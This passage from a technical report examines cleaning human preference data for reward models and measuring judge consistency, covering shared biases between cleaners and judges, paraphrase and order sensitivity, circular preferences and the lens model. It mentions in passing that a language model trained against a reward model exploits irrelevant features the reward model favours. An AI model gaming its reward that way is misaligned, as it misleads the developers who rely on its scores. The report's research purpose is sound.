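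An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs had barely improved results.

Cleaning helped much more when people guided it. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on filtered and flipped pairs scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 when only models guided the process, compared with 72.2 for uncleaned data. Annotators who had descriptions of each pair and outside tools raised a starting score of 71.0 by 3.2 points, while those who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4.

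Besides correcting mistakes, Liu and colleagues prioritised objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs when the annotator couldn't decide between the responses. In early tests, mixing opposite preferences had led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting. Their success is good evidence for removing unclear pairs when the goal is to predict clear preferences, but it provides less guidance on contested questions. When annotators without the tools relabelled verified pairs, they agreed with the earlier verdict on only 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective pairs.

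### When the judge resembles the cleaner

A chatbot trained on cleaned data can score better because the judge has the same biases as the program that did the cleaning. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain a long and a short response of equal quality, and that annotators chose the long one in 500. A language model that picks the long response 80% of the time checks the labels, and developers remove the pairs where its choice differs from the annotator's. This leaves 400 pairs in which the annotator chose the long response and 100 with the short one chosen. A chatbot trained on these pairs will learn to write longer answers than one trained on all 1,000. If the same language model compares the two chatbots, the one trained on cleaned data could win 80% of the time, although people would see no difference in quality.

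PrefCleanBench used GPT-4o, with the same instructions, both to clean the data for two of the methods and to judge which finished model won. This gave those two methods no obvious advantage. Removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged led to a win-tie rate of 49% on HH-RLHF, lower than for most of the methods that did not use GPT-4o.

Majority voting raises a more serious concern because the voters are reward models and the average scores also came from reward models. Yeh and Li used a separate model for scoring and repeated the test with two more, but these models may not judge independently of the voters. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from that ranking, and three of the six derive from the same Google model, Gemma-2-27B. One of the two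 extra scoring models is a smaller relative of one of the other three voters.

Reward models also share a measurable bias toward style. Liu and colleagues report results for four of the six voters on RM-Bench, which varies the presentation of good and bad responses. These four chose the better response 80–92% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, but only 42–56% of the time, close to chance, when the worse response did. A majority vote of such models could remove good labels from people who had preferred a plain, correct response.

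The choice of scoring model can change the conclusion. On UltraFeedback, three methods improved the average score in the main test, but none of the 13 methods did with one of the extra scoring models. Majority-vote removal still raised the score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and scoring model, so its benefit does not depend on a single model's quirks, though it could depend on quirks that all three scoring models share.

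Yeh and Li had both people and GPT-4o compare the original and cleaned models' responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts. They describe the agreement between people and GPT-4o as high but don't report kappa. Fifty comparisons from one dataset can't show whether people prefer the cleaned models in general, and the check covered only majority-vote removal.

Liu and colleagues have stronger human evidence. On a private test set, their 8-billion-parameter reward model matched people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This supports the claim that their data produced a better predictor of human choices. Chatbots trained with their model also scored higher than chatbots trained with an older reward model, but on benchmarks that usually use language models as judges. The researchers also tuned the cleaning to verified labels from fewer than 20 trained annotators, who may not judge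 responses as most users would.

### A test with fresh human judgments

To settle the question, researchers could start with one set of human preferences and train the same language model on several versions of it:

- the original pairs;
- a random subset as large as the cleaned version;
- a subset of the same size chosen only for the quality of its prompts;
- the pairs left after removing flagged labels;
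- all the pairs, with flagged labels flipped;
- all the pairs, with flagged labels rechecked by people.

Annotators who had not labelled the training data would then compare the finished models' responses to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each response. They should come from groups that differ in age, country, language and political views. They would need the options "no preference" and "both are bad", and the researchers would count each tie as half a win, so that equally good models scored 50%.

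Each group would need about 780 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 55% preference for the cleaned model. With its 200 prompts, PrefCleanBench could reliably detect only a preference of about 60% or more.

The researchers should report each group's results separately. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to a majority group that prefers the cleaned model 60% of the time, and the other 20% prefer it 40% of the time. The overall rate is 56%, which looks like a success even though the cleaned model is worse for the smaller group. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

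GPT-4o and the reward models that did the cleaning should score the same responses that people judge. If they favour the model trained on cleaned data by much more than people do, the difference directly measures the bias they share. If people also prefer that model, including over the models trained on random pairs and on better prompts, then removing the flagged labels has helped. If it only matches the model trained on better prompts, developers could leave the labels alone and choose their prompts more carefully.

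## Does learning from many labels make judgments more consistent?

People sometimes give different answers to the same question. A model trained on thousands of their answers may consistently give one of them, which could be useful even when nobody can say which answer is right. But that answer may be wrong, so developers have to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

### Three kinds of consistency

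A judge, whether a person or a program, can be consistent in several ways:

- Repetition: the judge gives the same answer when the same case comes up again.
- Rewording: the judge gives the same answer when the wording, format or order changes but the meaning does not.
- Logical fit: the judge's answers to different cases are compatible. For example, someone who prefers response A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A.

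A judge can pass all three tests and still be wrong. A filter that marks every comment acceptable never contradicts itself, but it accepts all 200 unacceptable comments in the running example. But inconsistency does reveal errors when a question has one right answer, because a judge who answers it two different ways must be wrong at least once.

Some models are consistent by design. A network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input, unless developers deliberately add randomness. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have circular preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. This would be true even if the scores were random numbers. The useful tests are therefore the ones a model could fail. For example, a reward model's score might change when the text is reworded, and a language model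 that compares two responses directly might change its choice when their order is swapped, or have circular preferences.

### How consistent people are

One person can be almost perfectly consistent on familiar material. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a scholar who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and encountered the same formulas again weeks or months later. Without a record of the earlier decisions, the scholar chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and always attached each word to the same other word. The scholar regards these figures as an upper bound because repeated formulas are the easiest phrases to label consistently.

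Ratings on a scale vary more. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language-model responses on three five-point scales. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. The average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points, equivalent to a fifth to a third of the ratings moving by one point and the rest staying the same.

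People's answers to contested moral questions are even less stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order.

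Stability was the share of these repeats in which a person gave the answer they chose more often. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59%. Average stability was at least 99% on the three questions where nearly everyone agreed, but 86–88% on the three contested ones. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis were perfectly stable on all six questions. A person with 86% stability would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

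Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency, since people took longer over answers to the contested questions that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Asking the same question several times should help with close calls like these. If someone has an independent 86% chance of giving their usual answer each time, the majority of five answers will match it about 98% of the time.

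A model trained on a single session can reproduce the variation in a person's answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With a simple linear method, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 78%. When the researchers replaced people's choices with those of a fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89%, because 60 choices are too few to determine a model precisely. Changes in people's answers may account for the remaining six or seven points of disagreement.

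People also answer differently when the form of the question changes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of annotators rate single responses from 1 to 7 and another group compare the same responses in pairs. They report that the ratings and comparisons disagreed in 59.4% of cases. Most of these disagreements, about 45% of all cases, involved a tie in only one format. The two formats favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of all cases.

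Agreement was still low. The two groups agreed 40.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each group chose each answer, for a kappa of about 0.11. Some of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people, since nobody did both tasks, but the form of the question probably matters too. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them separately marked it down for being dense.

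Which training data seemed better also depended on whether people compared or rated the responses. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

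### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists studied whether learning makes judgments more consistent long before anyone trained language models. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by rating 861 patients from 11 personality test scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that person's ratings, then used it to rate the patients.

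Although the weighted sums were fitted only to the psychologists' ratings, 86% of them matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they modelled. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on two occasions, but a weighted sum gives them the same rating every time.

The lens model, named after an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when this works. Its equation is

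*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The pieces of information that a judge uses, such as test scores, are called cues, and every term is a correlation:

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- *R*ₑ is environmental predictability, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments.
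- *G* is matching, the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- *C* is unmodelled knowledge, the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judgments that the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the weighted sum in the right direction.

The accuracy of the model that replaces the judge is *G* × *R*ₑ. Suppose a judge has no unmodelled knowledge (*C* = 0) and perfect matching (*G* = 1), with environmental predictability (*R*ₑ) of 0.6 and consistency of 0.8. The judge's accuracy is 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the model's is 1 × 0.6 = 0.60. The model is more accurate because it applies the judge's own policy without the judge's inconsistency, even though it has no new information about the truth.

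Unmodelled knowledge can reverse the result. The judge is more accurate than the model if

*C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²) > *G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ)

In the same case, the left side is *C* × 0.8 × 0.6 and the right side is 0.12, so the judge is more accurate than the model if *C* is above 0.25. With *C* at 0.5, the judge's accuracy is 0.72. A moderator might reach this level if she recognized regular users who tease each other and the model had no cue for that.

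The consistency term therefore measures more than whether a judge repeats their answers. A judge who follows a fixed rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as "reject any comment with a threat, whatever else it contains", may repeat every answer and still have an *R*ₛ below 1. If the rule is sound, replacing the judge with a weighted sum loses knowledge rather than removing noise.

### How much the models gained

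Goldberg's models were only slightly more accurate than the psychologists, averaging 0.31 against 0.28. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised accuracy to 0.35, but a model of that average reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency a model could correct. Models can still save effort, because a model of one expert needs no further ratings, while the average requires all 29 people to rate every patient.

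*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later found larger gains. It combined almost 320,000 judgments from 259 tasks, such as forecasting and diagnosis. People's average accuracy was 0.55 and their average consistency was 0.80, while models of the same people had an estimated accuracy of 0.64. These figures come from a working paper, and the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks.

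The models had less of an advantage when judges were experienced or had to find and assess the cues themselves. Unmodelled knowledge averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to work out the cues, compared with 0.03 where researchers supplied them. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) also found that models did better overall in 35 studies, but list several exceptions. In one study, clinicians who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot test results beat their models by 0.14 to 0.17, and five students beat theirs by 0.19.

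A model also keeps any error that is part of the judge's policy. Suppose the judge in the worked case weights the cues so badly that matching is −0.5. The judge's accuracy is then −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.24, and the model's is −0.30, so removing the inconsistency makes the judgments worse. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the evidence, a model of them will reproduce it. The chess models could outplay their teachers only because the teachers made different mistakes from one another.

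### Reward models and reworded responses

Neural networks have many more parameters than Goldberg's weighted sums and can respond to details that no person would consider relevant. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by altering the prompts and responses in RewardBench, the public test of reward models. Their 28 kinds of alteration included rewording, such as changing "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", as well as typing errors, added quotation marks and distracting comments in computer code. Some of these could slightly change the meaning or quality of a response, but the better response should still have scored higher.

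All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy. One problem was in the test itself, where every correct response to a mathematics question had its final answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so that model must have relied partly on the format, which a reader would ignore.

Wu and colleagues then trained two reward models of their own, one with standard training and the other with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better response higher.

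| Type of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Consistency training, original text | Consistency training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training roughly halved the loss on chat prompts, from 15.3 points to 7.9. It also helped with alterations other than paraphrases, so the model had learned to handle more than one kind of change. But it lowered accuracy on the original text in all four categories. On safety prompts, the accuracy gap between original and altered text shrank, but accuracy fell on both.

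These gaps also understate how often the models changed their answers. If an alteration turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, 30 answers have changed but the number of right answers falls by only 10. The standard model must have changed its preference in at least 15% of the chat tests, and the true figure could be much higher.

The extra consistency was useful in practice. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to improve a language model's output, the version guided by the consistent one won up to 59% of comparisons. A language model trained to raise its score will exploit any irrelevant detail that the reward model scores highly, so a reward model that is unaffected by such details may work better even if it is slightly less accurate on ordinary text.

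### Order and circular preferences

Developers often ask a language model which of two responses is better. If the model changes its answer when they swap the responses, it is reacting to the order. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o tended to favour the response it received first in every format the researchers tried. *Who can we trust?* (2026) and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) review earlier research and describe order effects and circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) as known weaknesses of language-model judges.

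In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a test for circularity. A judge compares every pair among *n* items, and the tester counts the circular triads, which are sets of three where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For an odd number of items, the coefficient of consistency is

*ζ* = 1 − 24*d* / (*n*³ − *n*)

where *d* is the number of circular triads. It is 1 if there are none and 0 if there are as many as possible. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would make a quarter of the triads circular.

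Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, are most likely when the responses are about equally good, because small influences then decide the comparison. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circular preferences in GPT-4-Turbo in all four of its test scenarios, and generally more of them when the models being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had more of them than GPT-4-Turbo. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

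Stronger judges tend to be more consistent, but a change that improves accuracy can reduce consistency. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asking models to reason in writing before choosing between two responses raised both their accuracy and the rate of circular preferences.

Careful people can also produce circular preferences, especially when developers pool their labels. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model trained equally on all these preferences would fit them best by giving the three responses the same score. Equal scores remove the circle, but they also hide that every annotator had a clear favourite.

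### Training a judge on cleaned comparisons

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, trained language-model judges on raw and cleaned versions of the same comparisons and measured the judges' consistency. Alibaba's large language model Qwen2.5-Max made the comparisons, judging responses by 14 language models to a set of prompts. It compared each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

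For each prompt, Yu and colleagues represented the comparison results as a network and looked for groups of responses that the recorded preferences connect in a loop. They ranked the responses in each group by how many comparisons each had won and discarded every judgment that didn't fit this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on the raw and the cleaned versions and tested it on responses from seven other models.

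Cleaning the data made the judge noticeably more consistent, reducing the share of responses in tangles from 64.28% to 50.50%. Its agreement with people's preferences improved by only 0.6%.

The percentages overstate how circular the judges' comparisons were. Suppose a judge's comparisons of seven responses all fit one ranking, except that the lowest-ranked response beats the highest. That one exception among 21 comparisons puts all seven responses in one tangle, for a score of 100%. Yet only 5 of the 35 triads are circular, and Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient is 0.64. Yu and colleagues also count three responses as a tangle if A beats B and both tie with C. They record a tie when a judge's answer changes after the responses are swapped, so some of the improvement may come from weaker order effects rather than fewer circles.

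The cleaning rule can't distinguish a mistaken judgment from a correct one that conflicts with the others. In the example, it would discard the lowest-ranked response's win over the highest-ranked, even if that was the only comparison the judge got right. Because a language model produced the labels, the experiment also doesn't show how cleaning human labels would affect consistency.

### More consistent but still wrong

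The sarcastic comments in the running example show how cleaning can improve consistency without improving accuracy. The three annotators labelled the 60 comments "unacceptable" in 171 of their 180 judgments. To test a model trained on these labels, the owners reword each comment without changing its meaning, which gives 120 versions in total.

Suppose the model classifies both versions of 48 comments as unacceptable and both versions of two comments as acceptable, but classifies the two versions differently for the other ten. It is consistent on 50 of the 60 comments. The owners then remove the nine dissenting labels and retrain the model, which now classifies all 120 versions as unacceptable.

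| Training labels | Consistent across versions | Accuracy if the sarcasm is hostile | Accuracy if the sarcasm is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 180 | 83% | 88% | 12% |
| Without the nine dissenting labels | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Removing the nine labels raises the model's consistency by the same amount whatever the writers meant. The owners therefore can't tell from the increase whether the removal corrected slips or left the model making the annotators' shared error every time.

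A uniform error can also be harder to notice. When a model gives different answers to two versions of the same joke, a user may complain or a moderator may investigate. If cleaning the labels leads the model to give the same wrong answer to both, there is no inconsistency to alert them.

### Testing each comment in several wordings

Researchers could separate the two effects with questions whose answers don't depend on annotators. Sarcasm would be suitable if commenters recorded at the time whether they were being sarcastic. At least 20 annotators would label each comment, then label it again some weeks later. This would show which mistakes people correct on a second reading and which ones most people make both times.

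The researchers would train the same language model on several versions of the labels:

- all the labels;
- the labels left after random removal;
- the labels left after removing those that disagree with the majority;
- the labels left after removing those that annotators changed on the second reading;
- all the labels, corrected to match what the writers meant.

The three versions with removals should contain equal numbers of labels, so that differences between them can't come from the amount of data.

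The test would use new comments, each worded in five ways that its writer had confirmed meant the same thing. For each comment, the researchers would record whether the model was right on all five wordings, some of them or none. If a model made random, independent errors 20% of the time, it would be wrong on all five wordings of only about 0.03% of comments. If it were wrong on all five more often than that, this would mean that its errors depended on the content of the comment.

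Among comments the model judges correctly only some of the time, removing random error should make it always right on some, while reinforcing a shared error should make it always wrong on some. Both changes make the model more consistent, so the researchers should report the always-right and always-wrong groups separately, with one breakdown for comments that most annotators understood and another for those that most misread. If removing minority labels makes the model always wrong on more of the misread comments than random removal does, the cleaning has reinforced the annotators' shared error.
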